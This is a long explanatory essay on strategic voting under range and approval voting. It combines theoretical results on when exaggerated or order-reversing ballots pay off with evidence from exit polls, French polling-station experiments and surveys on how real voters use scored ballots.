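Suppose a voter likes p best, then q, then r, then s, where p and q are liberals and r and s are conservatives. The other voters see no difference between the two liberals, or between the two conservatives, so each pair will finish almost level, but nobody knows which pair will be ahead. *Examples in which best Range Voting strategy is "dishonest" approval-style*, a page by Smith, gives the example of a country split evenly between the parties, where rain on election day will keep one side's voters at home, but nobody can tell which side's. The election will almost certainly come down to p against q or r against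 s.

She wants the largest possible gap between p and q, in case the liberals are ahead, and the largest possible gap between r and s, in case the conservatives are. Write v(p) for her score for p, and so on, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two gaps add up to

(v(p) − v(q)) + (v(r) − v(s)) = (v(p) − v(s)) − (v(q) − v(r))

If she is honest about order, v(q) is at least as high as v(r), so the last bracket is zero or more and the total can't exceed 1. She can score p, q, r and s as 1, 0, 0, 0 for a gap of 1 in the first race, as 1, 1, 1, 0 for a gap of 1 in the second, or as 1, ½, ½, 0 for a gap of ½ in each. If she gives 1 to p and r and 0 to q and s, the gap is 1 in both races, for a total of 2. That ballot puts r above q, although she prefers q, and it roughly doubles her chance of changing the result.

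Brams and Fishburn described a case of this kind in 1978. The computer scientist David Eppstein, a critic of range voting, uses the same pattern of scores on his blog 11011110. Both sides of the debate therefore accept that a voter can gain by reversing the order of candidates, but they disagree about how often the right conditions arise.

Smith invented a second example that doesn't need the candidates to come in pairs. Polls put A at 100, B at 80, C at 70 and D at 10. A voter's utilities are 0 for A, 20 for B, 25 for D and a very large number for C, her favourite. Smith works through the possible close finishes in order of likelihood:

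- A and B are the likeliest to tie, so she gives B the top score and A the bottom.
- C is her favourite and gets the top score.
- D can win only if the polls were completely wrong, and in that case D could be level with any of the other three. A win for one of them, picked at random, is worth more to her than a win for D, because it might be C. So D gets the bottom score.

Her best ballot therefore gives 1 to B and C and 0 to A and D, which puts B above D even though she likes D slightly better. If D is equally likely to be tied with each of the others, C's utility only has to be above 55, because the average of 0, 20 and 55 is 25.

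Smith's calculation assumes that polling errors follow a normal curve, even for errors as large as the one D would need. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, warns that the normal curve can mislead about such rare events. In his model, each vote has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded. He concludes that in a large electorate the best approval ballot never approves one candidate while leaving out another the voter likes better. That ballot approves everyone the voter prefers to the expected winner, and also the expected winner if the voter prefers that candidate to the runner-up. In Smith's example this means approving B, C and D.

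If D surged enough to tie another candidate, Laslier's model makes it overwhelmingly likely that the other would be A, the leader, while Smith thinks it could be any of the three. Smith's view looks more plausible in this example, since D can't tie A for first place unless B and C have collapsed too. But the disagreement hardly matters, because the chance that D will be in contention is minute. In Smith's simulations of elections with four and five candidates, fully strategic voting gained about one part in a thousand over simply approving everyone above a threshold.

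The rain example is harder to dismiss, because Laslier's result depends on errors being independent across candidates. In *Sincere Scoring Rules*, Nunez (2010) used a model with an uncertain number of voters and found that approval voting can lead to insincere voting when there are more than three candidates. *The strategic sincerity of Approval voting* (2014) traces some of these cases to correlation between the candidates' scores. Such correlation is common in real elections, since two candidates from the same party tend to gain and lose support together. But the reversal helps the voter only if both races within the parties are more likely to be close than any race between the parties, which is unusual.

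A voter also has to be uncertain about the other votes to gain from lying about her order. Smith shows that if she knows how everyone else has voted, at least one of her best ballots never scores a candidate above one she prefers. On that ballot, she gives the top score to her favorite among the candidates she can elect and to everyone she likes better, and the bottom score to everyone else.

Even with uncertainty, the gain from misreporting order can be tiny. In *Approval Voting: Three Examples*, Francesco De Sinopoli, Bhaskar Dutta and Jean-François Laslier construct a three-voter election in which one voter values the four candidates at 1,000, 867, 866 and 0. The other two voters choose their ballots partly at random, and her only best reply is to approve her first and third choices but not her second. That ballot gives her about 917.4 on average, compared with 917.0 for approving only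 her favourite.

Reversals become more common as the field grows. Smith simulated voters who go through the candidates from strongest to weakest in the polls and approve each one they like better than the average of those before. The same reasoning leads to the bottom score for D. Few of these voters reversed any of their preferences with four candidates, but 30 percent did with ten and 56 percent with twenty. These figures are rough, because the voters' tastes were random and the rule only approximates the best strategy. They still suggest that the advocates' argument applies much better to a final round with a few candidates than to a crowded primary.

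### What a tie at the top hides

The advocates' page concludes that range voting "encourages honesty better than every rank-ordering-based voting system". Within the limits of the three-candidate theorem, that is true of honesty about order, as long as ties count as honest. On a range ballot, L voters can raise M to the top beside L, which is honest under that definition. A ranking without ties doesn't allow this, so they can misreport only by reversing the order of candidates.

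The flattening still loses information. A ballot of 10 for L, 10 for M and 0 for R looks the same whether it comes from the left or from M's own supporters. An honest ranking of L, M, R would have shown that it came from the left. After the five defections in the instant-runoff election, 25 of the 30 left-wing ballots still show that their owners prefer L to M. With three candidates, an approval-style ballot shows only two of the voter's three pairwise preferences. With ten candidates there are 45 pairs, and a voter who approves five candidates shows her preference on 25 of them.

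The political scientist Richard Niemi objected in 1984 that having several sincere ballots to choose from "almost begs" voters to behave strategically. Endriss agrees that choosing among the sincere ballots is often worthwhile, and claims only that voters can safely ignore the insincere ones under certain conditions. eigentaylor sees the choice as a benefit, because two voters with the same ranking may differ over whether the second candidate is an acceptable substitute or merely a lesser evil. This defence is reasonable when voters draw the line according to their opinions of the candidates, but weaker when they draw it according to the polls, as the L voters did, because then a top score for M shows only that they feared R.

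Range voting has one advantage over approval voting here. A voter on the left who wants to stop R can give M a 9 instead of a 10. This keeps L ahead of M on her ballot and still gives M nine tenths of her full weight against R. In the example, electing M takes nine such voters, compared with eight who give M the full 10.

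## Why a voter who wants to win exaggerates

The left-wing voter who gives M a 9 instead of a 10 gives up a tenth of her influence on the race between M and R. Critics of range voting say that a voter who wants to win should pick one race and use her full influence on it. Shentrup (2013), in *Score Voting vs. Approval Voting*, quotes a member of the German Pirate Party on how to fill in a ballot that runs from −3 to +3: "Favorites to +3, all other -3. Otherwise, voting power is wasted." Shentrup, who campaigns for range voting, rejects the conclusion that approval voting is therefore just as good, but agrees that the tactical advice is approximately right.

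### What a single ballot can change

In a large election, one ballot hardly ever changes the result, and it can do so only if two candidates are nearly tied for first place without it. Suppose those two are A and B. A voter who scores A ten points above B elects A if B leads by less than ten points among the other voters. A voter who scores A only four points above B elects A only if that lead is less than four points. If every small lead is about equally likely, the ten-point gap is two and a half times as likely to change the winner.

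With many voters, one small lead is about as likely as another. Suppose a million people vote independently, and the difference between a voter's scores for A and B has a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between the two totals then has a standard deviation of 5,000. Even if polls put A 20,000 points ahead, making a near-tie very unlikely, a tie and a 10-point lead for B are equally likely to within 1 percent under the bell curve.

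Now write u_i for how much the voter would like candidate i to win, v_i for the score she gives, and p_ij for the chance, per point of gap, that her ballot decides a near-tie between i and j. Her expected gain from voting, compared with staying at home, is the sum over all pairs of

p_ij × (v_i − v_j) × (u_i − u_j)

Each term multiplies the chance that her gap decides the race by what she gains if it does. Collecting everything that multiplies v_i turns the whole sum into v_i × D_i, added up over the candidates, where

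D_i = the sum over rivals j of p_ij × (u_i − u_j)

D_i contains no scores, so an extra point for candidate i is worth D_i whether it raises the score from 0 to 1 or from 9 to 10. If D_i is positive, she should give i the highest score, and if it is negative, the lowest. If D_i is exactly zero, the score makes no difference.

Suppose a voter values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0, so her honest ballot on a 0 to 10 scale is 10, 6, 0. If an AB near-tie is five times as likely as either of the others, D_B is 5 × (6 − 10) + 1 × (6 − 0) = −14, and she gives B 0. If a BC near-tie is the one five times as likely, D_B is 1 × (6 − 10) + 5 × (6 − 0) = +26, and she gives B 10. In both cases D_A is positive and D_C is negative, so she gives A 10 and C 0.

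| Relative chances of AB, AC and BC near-ties | D_B | Gain from 10, 0, 0 | Gain from 10, 6, 0 | Gain from 10, 10, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1 | −14 | **300** | 216 | 160 |
| 1, 1, 5 | +26 | 140 | 296 | **400** |

The honest ballot comes second in both rows. No choice of near-tie chances would put it first, because its gain is always six tenths of the way from the gain of 10, 0, 0 to the gain of 10, 10, 0. The best score for B is 0 when AB near-ties are more than one and a half times as likely as BC near-ties, and 10 when they are less than one and a half times as likely.

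Advocates of range voting don't dispute this. Smith (2005), in *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems*, proves that approval-style ballots are best, or negligibly short of best, if three-way near-ties are too rare to matter and a ballot's chance of breaking a tie is proportional to the gap between the scores it gives the tied candidates. (COAF is Smith's label for a family of rules that add up points.) He also proves this by assuming instead that each candidate is far more likely to win than the next. The voter can then set her scores from the strongest candidate down, as in his four-candidate example, because the later candidates are too unlikely to win to affect the earlier decisions.

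### Why a middle score is a poor hedge

Hacker News commenter amalcon argues that raising a candidate's score from 4 to 5 has exactly the same effect as raising it from 5 to 6, so if the first step is worth taking, so is the second. This was a reply to AnthonyMouse, who defended a view many people share, that a middle score is prudent when a voter can't tell which race will be close. AnthonyMouse argued that if B's close race might be with either A or C, giving B a 10 or a 0 puts "all of your eggs in one basket", while a 5 protects the voter a little in both races.

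Amalcon is right about large elections. A hedged bet pays something whichever horse wins, but a 5 for B only shifts the chances of A, B and C, one of whom wins outright. Fear of C doesn't change this. A voter who dreads C has a large gap between u_B and u_C, which makes D_B more positive and pushes B's score towards the top of the scale.

The incentive to give only the highest and lowest scores also depends on the scale having fixed ends and on officials adding the scores as written. A book passage reproduced in Accurate Democracy's *Different uses for voting* describes a rule that first divides each voter's scores by the standard deviation of those scores. Under this rule, giving a candidate a middle score lowers the standard deviation, which widens the gaps between the other candidates. A ballot that scores A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0 puts A ahead of C by 2.43, while one that scores them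 at 10, 0 and 0 puts A ahead of C by only 2.12.

### Drawing the line without knowing the tie chances

No voter knows the chance of each near-tie, but a rough rule comes close to the best ballot. Shentrup (2008), in *Range Voting "threshhold strategy" made easy*, advises giving the top score to every candidate you rate above the winner's expected score, and the bottom score to the rest. His example is the 2008 Democratic primary, with honest scores of 10 for Dodd, 9 for Gravel, 8 for Obama, 6 for Richardson, 5 for Kucinich, 3 for Biden, 1 for Edwards and 0 for Clinton. He puts the chances of winning at 45 percent for Obama, 43 for Clinton and 12 for Edwards. The winner's expected score is 0.45 × 8 + 0.43 × 0 + 0.12 × 1 = 3.72, so Dodd, Gravel, Obama, Richardson and Kucinich get the top score.

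This rule follows from the formula for D_i if the probability of a near-tie between two candidates is proportional to the product of their chances of winning. D_i then has the same sign as u_i minus the expected value of the winner. In the table above, the weights 5, 1, 1 correspond to winning chances of 5/11 each for A and B and 1/11 for C. The expected value of the winner is then 7.3, so B, at 6, is worth less than the expected winner. With weights 1, 1, 5, the expected value drops to 3.6, and B is worth more.

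In 2024 the critic David Eppstein derived the same kind of ballot without using utilities. His voter ranks the candidates and assigns a probability to each pair that might finish first and second. If the top two turn out to be B and C, and she prefers B, she will wish she had given B the maximum score of 1 and C the minimum of 0. Her regret is the distance between those scores and the ones she gave, and she chooses the ballot with the least expected regret. That ballot gives a candidate 1 if he is more likely to be the one she prefers of the top two than the one she doesn't, and 0 otherwise.

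Eppstein correctly says the only important assumption is that regret is linear in the scores, but his model does not derive it. Suppose a voter prefers A to B to C and thinks the top two are five times as likely to be A and B as B and C. If regret grew with the square of the distance from the best score, the voter would do best to give B one sixth of the maximum. The case for linearity is that a ballot's chance of breaking a tie between two candidates is proportional to the gap between their scores on it. The model also leaves out strength of preference. If the top two are only 1.2 times as likely to be A and B as B and C, Eppstein's voter gives B a 0. But a voter who values A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0 does better by giving B the top score, because 1.2 × (−4) + 6 is positive.

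He doesn't expect everyone to vote this way, and sorts voters by motive:

- *Individualists* want the result to match their own preferences, so for them exaggeration is rational.
- *Collectivists* want the result to match the preferences of the whole electorate, and should score honestly if they think the others are collectivists too.
- *Norm-followers* believe that a scored ballot calls for candour and value that above winning.
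- *Naive voters* take the ballot for a survey and don't realise that there is any other way to fill it in.
- *Effort-avoiders* may score honestly because it is easier than calculating, or give everyone a top or bottom score because that is easier still.

Eppstein objects, based on his experience in polarised committees, that range voting makes the strategic ballot so obvious that exaggeration becomes common and puts honest voters at a disadvantage. He thinks the method can work where everybody is a collectivist, as in some academic programme committees and grant panels.

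Few voters in a contested election will meet Eppstein's definition of a collectivist, who has to want her own opinion to count for no more than its fair share. If a public-spirited voter is sure that Arden would be best for the country and Cole a disaster, the algebra applies to her as it does to a selfish voter, with u_i standing for the good of the country.

### When every voter reasons this way

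The argument so far has held everyone else's ballots fixed. If all voters exaggerate, the totals change, and so do the likely near-ties on which each voter based her ballot. Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, address this by looking for a *voting equilibrium*, in which voters choose their best ballots given their beliefs about which candidates may tie, and the result is consistent with those beliefs. Such equilibria always exist, but different voting rules can have very different sets of them.

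Núñez and Laslier (2014) prove in *Preference intensity representation* that range and approval voting are strategically equivalent in large elections. Every equilibrium under one rule has a counterpart under the other, with the same beliefs about ties and the same likely winners.

Their proof relies on *extremal* ballots, meaning ballots that don't score all the candidates alike and aren't a blend of other ballots. The ballot 10, 6, 0 isn't extremal because it blends 60 percent of 10, 10, 0 with 40 percent of 10, 0, 0. In equilibrium a voter casts 10, 6, 0 only if D_B is zero, since otherwise she would gain by raising or lowering B's score. She would therefore do equally well with either ballot in the blend.

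Suppose 1,000 such voters give B a 6. If 600 of them give B a 10 instead and the other 400 give B a 0, B still gets 6,000 points from them, so beliefs about ties don't have to change and nobody has a new reason to vote differently. Doing the same for every other middle score produces an equilibrium in which every score is 0 or 10. Dividing those scores by ten turns it into an equilibrium of approval voting.

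By the theorem, adding new ballots matters to strategic voters only if those ballots are not blends of ones they already had. Moving from plurality to approval voting gives them something new, because no blend of one-candidate ballots produces 1, 1, 0. Allowing marks between 0 and 1 adds only blends of approval ballots. *Cumulative voting*, in which each voter divides a fixed stock of points among the candidates however she likes, is equivalent to plurality because every division of the points is a blend of ballots that give them all to one candidate.

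The theorem makes strong assumptions. Every voter maximises her expected utility, all voters hold the same beliefs about ties, and three-way ties are negligible. Voters also think a candidate with a lower expected total is far less likely to be tied for first place than one with a higher total. The equivalence is between sets of equilibria. One electorate may have several equilibria with different winners, so voters who switch from approval to range voting could settle on a different one. Most importantly, the theorem doesn't apply to people who score honestly on principle, so it supports the lower-bound argument only for an electorate in which everybody is strategic.

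### Small electorates and three-way ties

In a committee, the chance that your ballot changes the result may not be proportional to the gap between the scores you give two candidates, and then a middle score can be best. Smith gives an example with three voters and scores from 0 to 1. You value A at 10, B at 5 and C at 0. You know that the other two voters' scores for A, B and C total either 1, 1.1 and 1 or 0, 1.1 and 1.2, but you don't know which.

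| Your ballot | If the others total 1, 1.1, 1 | If the others total 0, 1.1, 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | A wins | C wins |
| 1, 1, 0 | B wins | B wins |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | A wins | B wins |

No approval-style ballot does as well as 1, 0.5, 0 in both cases. If the cases are equally likely, the middle score is worth 7.5 on average, and the best approval-style ballot is worth 5. The middle score works here because you know the totals to within a tenth of a point. Raising B's score from 0 to just over 0.1 stops C in one case, raising it past 0.9 defeats A in the other, and changes between those points have no effect. A score of 0.2 or 0.8 would do just as well, so the honest 0.5 succeeds only because it happens to fall in that range.

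Smith's simulations show the same thing. In one, you face a voter whose ballot you know and another who scores at random, and you value A at 1, B at 0.832 and C at 0. Over 25 million trials, scoring B at about 0.58 gave the best average result, 0.8512, compared with 0.8436 for an honest score and 0.8359 for the better of the two exaggerations. In a second simulation, you face two random voters and value B at 0.940. The best score for B was about 0.46, which beat the better exaggeration by only 0.004, compared with 0.015 in the first. In both simulations, an honest score did better than either exaggeration but worse than the best score, which understated B's value.

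Middle scores can also survive when everyone in a small group is calculating. Núñez and Laslier construct a seven-member committee that scores three candidates from 0 to 2:

- Three members give A a 2 and the others nothing.
- One gives C a 2 and the others nothing.
- One gives C a 2 and picks B's score at random.
- Two members value B at 6, C at 1 and A at 0. Each gives B a 2 and C a 1.

If either of the last two raised C to 2, C would win, which is worth 1 to her. If she lowered C to 0, A would win or tie with B, which is also worth 1 on average. If she leaves C at 1, A and C tie, or all three do, which is worth about 1.11. None of the seven can do better by changing her ballot.

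The argument also has a gap when three-way ties are possible. In *Personal Utility vs Strategy Analysis of "Range-2" three-candidate election*, Lomax and Smith use a ballot with scores of 0, 1 and 2 and work through every pattern of votes in which one more ballot could matter. They consider a voter who values A at 20 and C at 0. With only two-way near-ties, her gain from scoring A, B and C 2, 1, 0 is exactly halfway between her gains from 2, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 0, so it never beats both.

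If each three-way pattern is as likely as each two-way one, 2, 1, 0 is the best ballot when B is worth between about 14.5 and 15.4. If each three-way pattern is a hundred times less likely, that range shrinks to between 10.12 and 10.17, which a voter in a national election can ignore.

Eppstein's bad experiences came from committees, where exaggerating is least certain to be the best strategy. But to find a middle score that works better than exaggerating, a member needs to know her colleagues' ballots quite precisely. If she doesn't, she may well give only the top and bottom scores.

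### How much an honest ballot gives up

Advocates reply that exaggeration may be the best strategy but isn't much better than honesty. Shentrup, relying on Smith's simulations, says that with three candidates an honest ballot has at least about 91 percent of the effect of a perfectly strategic one, and with five candidates at least 80 percent.

The algebra gives a similar figure for a voter who knows nothing about the race and so treats all three near-ties as equally likely. If she values the candidates at 10, 6 and 0, her best ballot is 10, 10, 0, which gains her 160. Her honest ballot gains 152, or 95 percent as much. Whatever value she puts on B, a normalised honest ballot gains at least about 93 percent as much as her best ballot.

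Real voters usually know something about the race, and the more the chances of a near-tie differ between pairs of candidates, the more a voter can lose by scoring honestly. In the earlier table, the honest ballot yields 72 percent of the best possible gain in one row and 74 percent in the other. If only A and B can win, it yields 40 percent, because only four of the ten available points separate them. For a voter who rates the two front-runners 10 and 9, it yields 10 percent.

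Shentrup accepts that honesty is a poor strategy when the voter sees little difference between the front-runners. He suggests giving one of them the top score and the other the bottom, and scoring everyone else honestly. In the primary example, under the same assumption about near-ties as before, his fully honest ballot keeps about 78 percent of the best possible gain, while one that only raises Obama from 8 to 10 keeps about 98 percent. The honest scores for Dodd, Gravel, Richardson, Kucinich and Biden lost him nothing, since none of the five had a real chance. So a nearly optimal range ballot can include honest scores for minor candidates, though the scores that decide the election are still exaggerated.

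Amalcon, who looked at the simulation behind the 91 percent figure, says the figure is for "scaled sincerity", meaning normalised ballots. Amalcon also says that a simple rule of approving every candidate above the average beat all the honest-style ballots with ten or more voters. That result agrees with the algebra. It also weakens Shentrup's claim that the honest ballot is the one that takes "essentially no thought", because stretching eight opinions to fit a scale is harder than sorting them into better and worse than average.

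Shentrup also argues that many voters would get the strategy wrong and end up worse off than if they had been honest. That could happen. If the likely near-tie is between B and C and the voter in the table gives B a 0, she gains 140, less than half of what the honest ballot would give her. If the likely near-tie is between A and B and she gives B a 10, she gains 160 instead of 216.

But even if she doesn't know which near-tie to expect, she can still do better by going to the end of the scale than by voting honestly. If she thinks the two rows of the table are equally likely, 10, 10, 0 gains an average of 280, compared with 256 for the honest ballot and 220 for 10, 0, 0. The honest ballot does better only if she misapplies the rule or misreads the polls, and Shentrup offers no measurement of how often voters would do either.

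Small errors probably do little harm, since a simple threshold did almost as well as the exact best ballot in Smith's simulations. *Sincere Score Voting is a good strategy* (Shentrup, 2017) goes further, claiming that an honest ballot is better even than "an optimal 'approval' vote". That can't be right in a large election, and it contradicts the 91 percent figure in the same post.

His 2013 article gives a better reply. One ballot is so unlikely to change a large election that voting is a waste of time for somebody who cares only about the result. People who vote anyway must value something else, such as saying what they think, and a finer scale lets them say it more exactly. This does show that an honest voter gives up only a fraction of an already tiny chance of changing the result. But writing 0 takes no longer than writing 6, so a voter with even a slight wish to affect the result loses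 nothing by exaggerating, unless she also has some wish to be candid.

Like-minded voters can gain more by acting together. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) simulated elections under eight voting rules to estimate how often sincere voting is a *core equilibrium*, meaning that no group of voters can change the result to its own advantage. Instant-runoff voting was the least vulnerable to strategic voting. Range voting was among the most vulnerable, along with approval voting, the Borda count and Coombs, a runoff that eliminates the candidate with the most last places. The town with the rubbish tip is vulnerable by this standard, because 37 of Arden's supporters could together change the winner without misstating their order of preference.

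## What voters do with scored ballots

Several teams have collected range ballots and found that most people use the middle of the scale, and many don't give even their favourite the top score. Strategic voters in a large election would give almost nothing but top and bottom scores. But almost none of the collected ballots counted, so the people who filled them in had nothing to lose by scoring honestly.

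### The 2004 exit poll

Advocates often say that 26 percent of range voters cast approval-style ballots, a figure from *What if the 2004 US presidential election had been held using Range* (Smith, Quintal and Greene, 2005). On election day, Smith and Greene stood near three polling places on Long Island and asked people who had just voted to score seven presidential candidates from 0 to 100. They collected 122 ballots, including their own two.

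The pollsters were campaigning for range voting while testing it. They gave each voter a short talk on why it might be better than plurality, and the instructions on the ballot included the claim that tactics "tend to play a smaller role in range voting". The ballot did ask people to vote as they would in a real range election, but most wanted to finish within a minute. Greene made his 54 voters fill in every line and encouraged them to give 0 to candidates they didn't know, while Smith let his 68 leave blanks, an inconsistency the two men call "an amateurish mistake".

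Smith and colleagues print every ballot, so anyone can recount them. The 26 percent appears to include five people who scored nobody. Of the 117 who scored someone, 26 (22 percent) used only 0s, 100s and blanks. All but four of those 26 gave 100 to just one candidate, the equivalent of a plurality vote.

But a voter can exaggerate where it matters without casting an approval-style ballot. Only George W. Bush and John Kerry could win in 2004, so a Kerry supporter who gave Kerry 100, Bush 0 and the independent Ralph Nader 50 had used her full influence on the result. The gap between a voter's scores for Bush and Kerry is therefore a better test. Of the 117 printed ballots, 39 put the two at opposite ends of the scale, and 61 put them at least 80 points apart. So two-thirds of these voters gave up some influence over the result, but slightly more than half gave up no more than a fifth of their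 influence. Some of the wide gaps were no doubt sincere.

Advocates draw a stronger conclusion. *Range voting "Encourages honesty"* subtracts the 26 percent from 100 and reports that at least 74 percent of range voters are honest or partly so. *Honesty and Strategy in real-world voters*, another advocates' page, adds a poll of 36 voters in the 2006 race for governor of Texas. None of them cast an approval-style ballot, though the page notes that two of the ballots might count as strategic. The page then compares these results with the 90 percent of Nader's admirers who voted for somebody else in 2000, and calls the difference one of the largest swings ever seen in voter studies.

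This comparison doesn't hold up, because Nader's admirers were choosing a president, while the people in the exit polls were answering a pollster. The two figures also measure different kinds of honesty. The plurality voters count as dishonest because they didn't vote for their favourite, while a range voter counts as at least partly honest if she gives even one candidate an intermediate score.

Smith and colleagues also checked whether one side's voters were more strategic than the other's, since a camp that scores cautiously is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. They found no difference between Bush and Kerry supporters, but estimate that they would have needed about 100,000 ballots to detect one reliably.

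### Grades in French polling stations

The French experiments are much better. On 22 April 2012, during the first round of the presidential election, Baujard and colleagues invited 4,319 voters at five polling stations to cast trial ballots after their official ones, and 2,340 accepted. Each participant filled in an approval ballot and a scored ballot. The scale ran from 0 to 2 in Saint-Étienne, from −1 to 1 in Louvigny, a small town near Caen, and from 0 to 20 in Strasbourg. The researchers asked participants to treat the trial as a real vote.

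Some voters who filled out both an approval ballot and a scored ballot contradicted themselves by approving one candidate but not another, then giving the second a higher grade. Under 4 percent did this with either of the three-step scales, compared with 8.9 percent with the 0 to 20 scale. The researchers attributed the higher rate mainly to the difficulty of using so many grades.

On the 0 to 20 scale, 42 percent of all grades were 0, 2.9 percent were 20, and 55 percent were in between. With ten candidates, 2.9 percent is an average of about 0.29 top grades per ballot, so at most 29 percent of voters can have given anybody a 20. The rest gave up influence by not giving their favourite full marks. French schools mark pupils out of 20, often with 10 as the pass mark, so many voters probably graded the politicians as a teacher would. Two-thirds of the grades were multiples of 5.

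These percentages depend on heavy corrections. Participation was voluntary and conservative voters mostly stayed away, so the researchers weighted the ballots to match the official national result. In Strasbourg, a ballot from a supporter of the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen counted 16 times as much as one from a supporter of the Green candidate, Eva Joly. Each scale was also used in a different place, so differences between towns could explain some of the differences between scales.

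In 2017 the researchers fixed the second problem by handing out different scales at random within the same polling stations. Baujard and colleagues collected 661 usable ballots in Hérouville-Saint-Clair, where voters received a scale of either 0 to 3 or 0 to 5, and 1,016 in Strasbourg, where they received one of four shorter scales. Every voter also filled in an approval ballot. The Hérouville results show how few people voted as the algebra recommends:

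| Hérouville, 2017 | Scale 0 to 3 | Scale 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Used only the top and bottom grades | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| Used only the top and bottom grades for the five major candidates | 18% | 8.7% |
| Used the full length of the scale | 83.5% | 65.0% |

The second row matters most, because voters lose nothing by honestly grading a candidate who has no chance. Even in that row, fewer than one voter in five used only the extreme grades. That share fell from 18 percent on the shorter scale to 8.7 percent on the longer one. Voters received their scale at random, and a voter who is exaggerating has no reason to behave differently when the scale is longer. So about half of the extreme ballots on the shorter scale probably came from people who were rounding their opinions and would have used a middle grade if the ballot had offered a suitable one.

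The researchers' main worry is based on the last row. On the 0 to 5 scale, about a third of voters never used the top grade. A voter whose grades run from 0 to 3 has less influence than one who uses the whole scale. On an approval ballot, both would give 1 and 0 and count equally. The longer scale therefore gives more weight to strategic voters, because more of the others don't use the full range.

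Sylvain Spinelli, who runs an association promoting a scale from −2 to +2, gives a kinder account, which the researchers quote. He says voters who avoid the ends of the scale are "abstaining just a bit" and leaving the decision to people with stronger views. That reasonably describes voters who know what they are giving up. But Spinelli also thinks voters may confuse voting with marking schoolwork, and those who make that mistake haven't chosen to abstain.

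### Negative grades and disliked candidates

In 2012, the scales −1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 2 gave different results, even though adding 1 to every grade on a ballot doesn't change the order of the candidates. After conversion to a common scale, the average grade was 0.82 on the scale with a negative grade and 0.56 on the other. Le Pen fell from fifth place to eighth, behind three minor candidates, although voters still gave her the top grade more often than they gave it to any of those three.

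Obscure candidates did better on the scale from −1 to 1 than on the scale from 0 to 2, partly because officials would have counted a blank as 0, which is the middle grade on the first scale and the lowest on the second. In 2017 the researchers counted every blank as the lowest grade and told the voters so, but the effect remained. In Strasbourg, the little-known Jacques Cheminade scored 0.14 on the 0 to 2 scale and 0.37 on the −1 to 1 scale, once 1 is added to make the scales comparable. Le Pen's score hardly changed, from 0.15 to 0.18. Voters were reluctant to give a −1 to someone they knew nothing about, but were willing to give one to Le Pen.

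The labels may have changed the winner among the Strasbourg participants. The left-wing candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon led the Socialist Benoît Hamon by 1.22 to 1.09 on the 0 to 2 scale, but Hamon led by 1.28 to 1.21 on the scale with the negative grade. Only about 250 people used each scale, and Hamon's lead is small enough to be due to chance, though the rise in his score probably isn't.

Voters also graded different kinds of candidates differently. Baujard and colleagues call a major candidate "polarising" if voters who don't approve of the candidate nearly always give the lowest grade. Le Pen fits this description best. In Hérouville, only 7 percent of the people who didn't approve of her gave her a middle grade, on either scale. For the centrist Emmanuel Macron, it was 40 percent on the 0 to 3 scale and 45 percent on the longer one. So voters gave many extreme scores, mostly to candidates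 they probably detested, and graded the others more carefully.

Many of Macron's supporters also held back from giving him the top grade. Of those who approved of him, 44 percent gave him less than the top grade on the 0 to 3 scale, and 73 percent did so on the 0 to 5 scale. But his score hardly changed, because many non-approvers gave him more than a 0. He received 48 percent of the maximum on both the approval ballot and the 0 to 3 scale, and 45 percent on the 0 to 5 scale. Mélenchon came first among the Hérouville participants on all three ballots. The researchers warn that the lower grades from approvers and the points from non-approvers happened to cancel out and might not do so every time.

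Longer scales helped little-known candidates. Jean Lassalle, for example, went from 5 percent of the maximum on the approval ballot to 12 percent on the 0 to 5 scale. In 2004, Smith and colleagues found that three minor candidates did about nine times better on their range ballots than in a separate approval poll that Quintal ran near Philadelphia, though her voters had to write in any extra candidates they approved. Advocates call this the "nursery effect" and count it in favour of range voting because it could help new parties survive. The French researchers doubt that an advantage for unknown candidates is good for democracy.

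The French voting experiments continued in 2022. That November, in a foreword to *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2013), Samuel Ferey looked forward to a comparison of the 2012 results with those of 2017 and 2022.

### Range ballots compared with honest opinions

None of these studies shows how far a voter's grades differ from her real opinions, because nobody asked for the opinions separately. *Comparing Voting Methods* (Igersheim, Durand and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that collected both. In the five days before the 2016 US presidential election, 2,367 members of an online panel voted under several rules, including range voting on a 0 to 5 scale, and said on the same scale how much they "honestly" wanted each candidate to be elected. Advocates were involved in this study too. The Center for Election Science designed the survey, and its then director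 was a co-author.

A random half of the sample saw the four candidates of the actual election, and the other half saw nine, including Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz. With nine candidates, the average honest rating was 1.41 and the average range score was 1.78. With four, the figures were 1.58 and 1.77. People exaggerated, mostly upwards. Sanders gained 0.37 points and Cruz 0.40, and the increase for a candidate reached 0.65 in some groups of supporters. These increases are far smaller than full exaggeration would produce, and voters still used the middle grades.

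In the town with the rubbish tip, the winner changed when a hopeless candidate withdrew, because all the voters stretched their scores again. The survey respondents seem to have stretched theirs very little when the list of candidates changed. Hillary Clinton's average score was 2.33 on a list of four candidates and 2.32 on a list of nine, and Donald Trump's was 1.89 and 2.00. Clinton's approval, however, fell from 50 percent on the shorter list to 40 percent on the longer one. The small changes in scores support Hillinger's claim that voters can have a fixed value for each candidate, at least when nothing depends on their answers.

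Asking people for their honest opinion and their range vote in one questionnaire, on the same scale, probably makes the two answers more similar. Someone who has just given Clinton a 3 may repeat that score without reconsidering.

### Voters with money at stake

Laboratory experiments can give people a stake in the result by paying them according to who wins. *La question du vote. Expérimentations en laboratoire et In Situ* (Baujard, Igersheim and Laslier, 2016) describes one in which 21 participants elected one of five imaginary candidates, who stood at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20. Each participant also had a position on the line and earned 20 euros minus one euro for each unit of distance from the winner, so someone at 12 would earn 18 euros if the candidate at 10 or 14 won, but 9 if the candidate at 1 did. The group voted several times in a row under the same rule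 and heard the result each time, so people could learn. Three of the rules were range voting with the scales from the 2012 polling stations, and under these the two outermost candidates never won.

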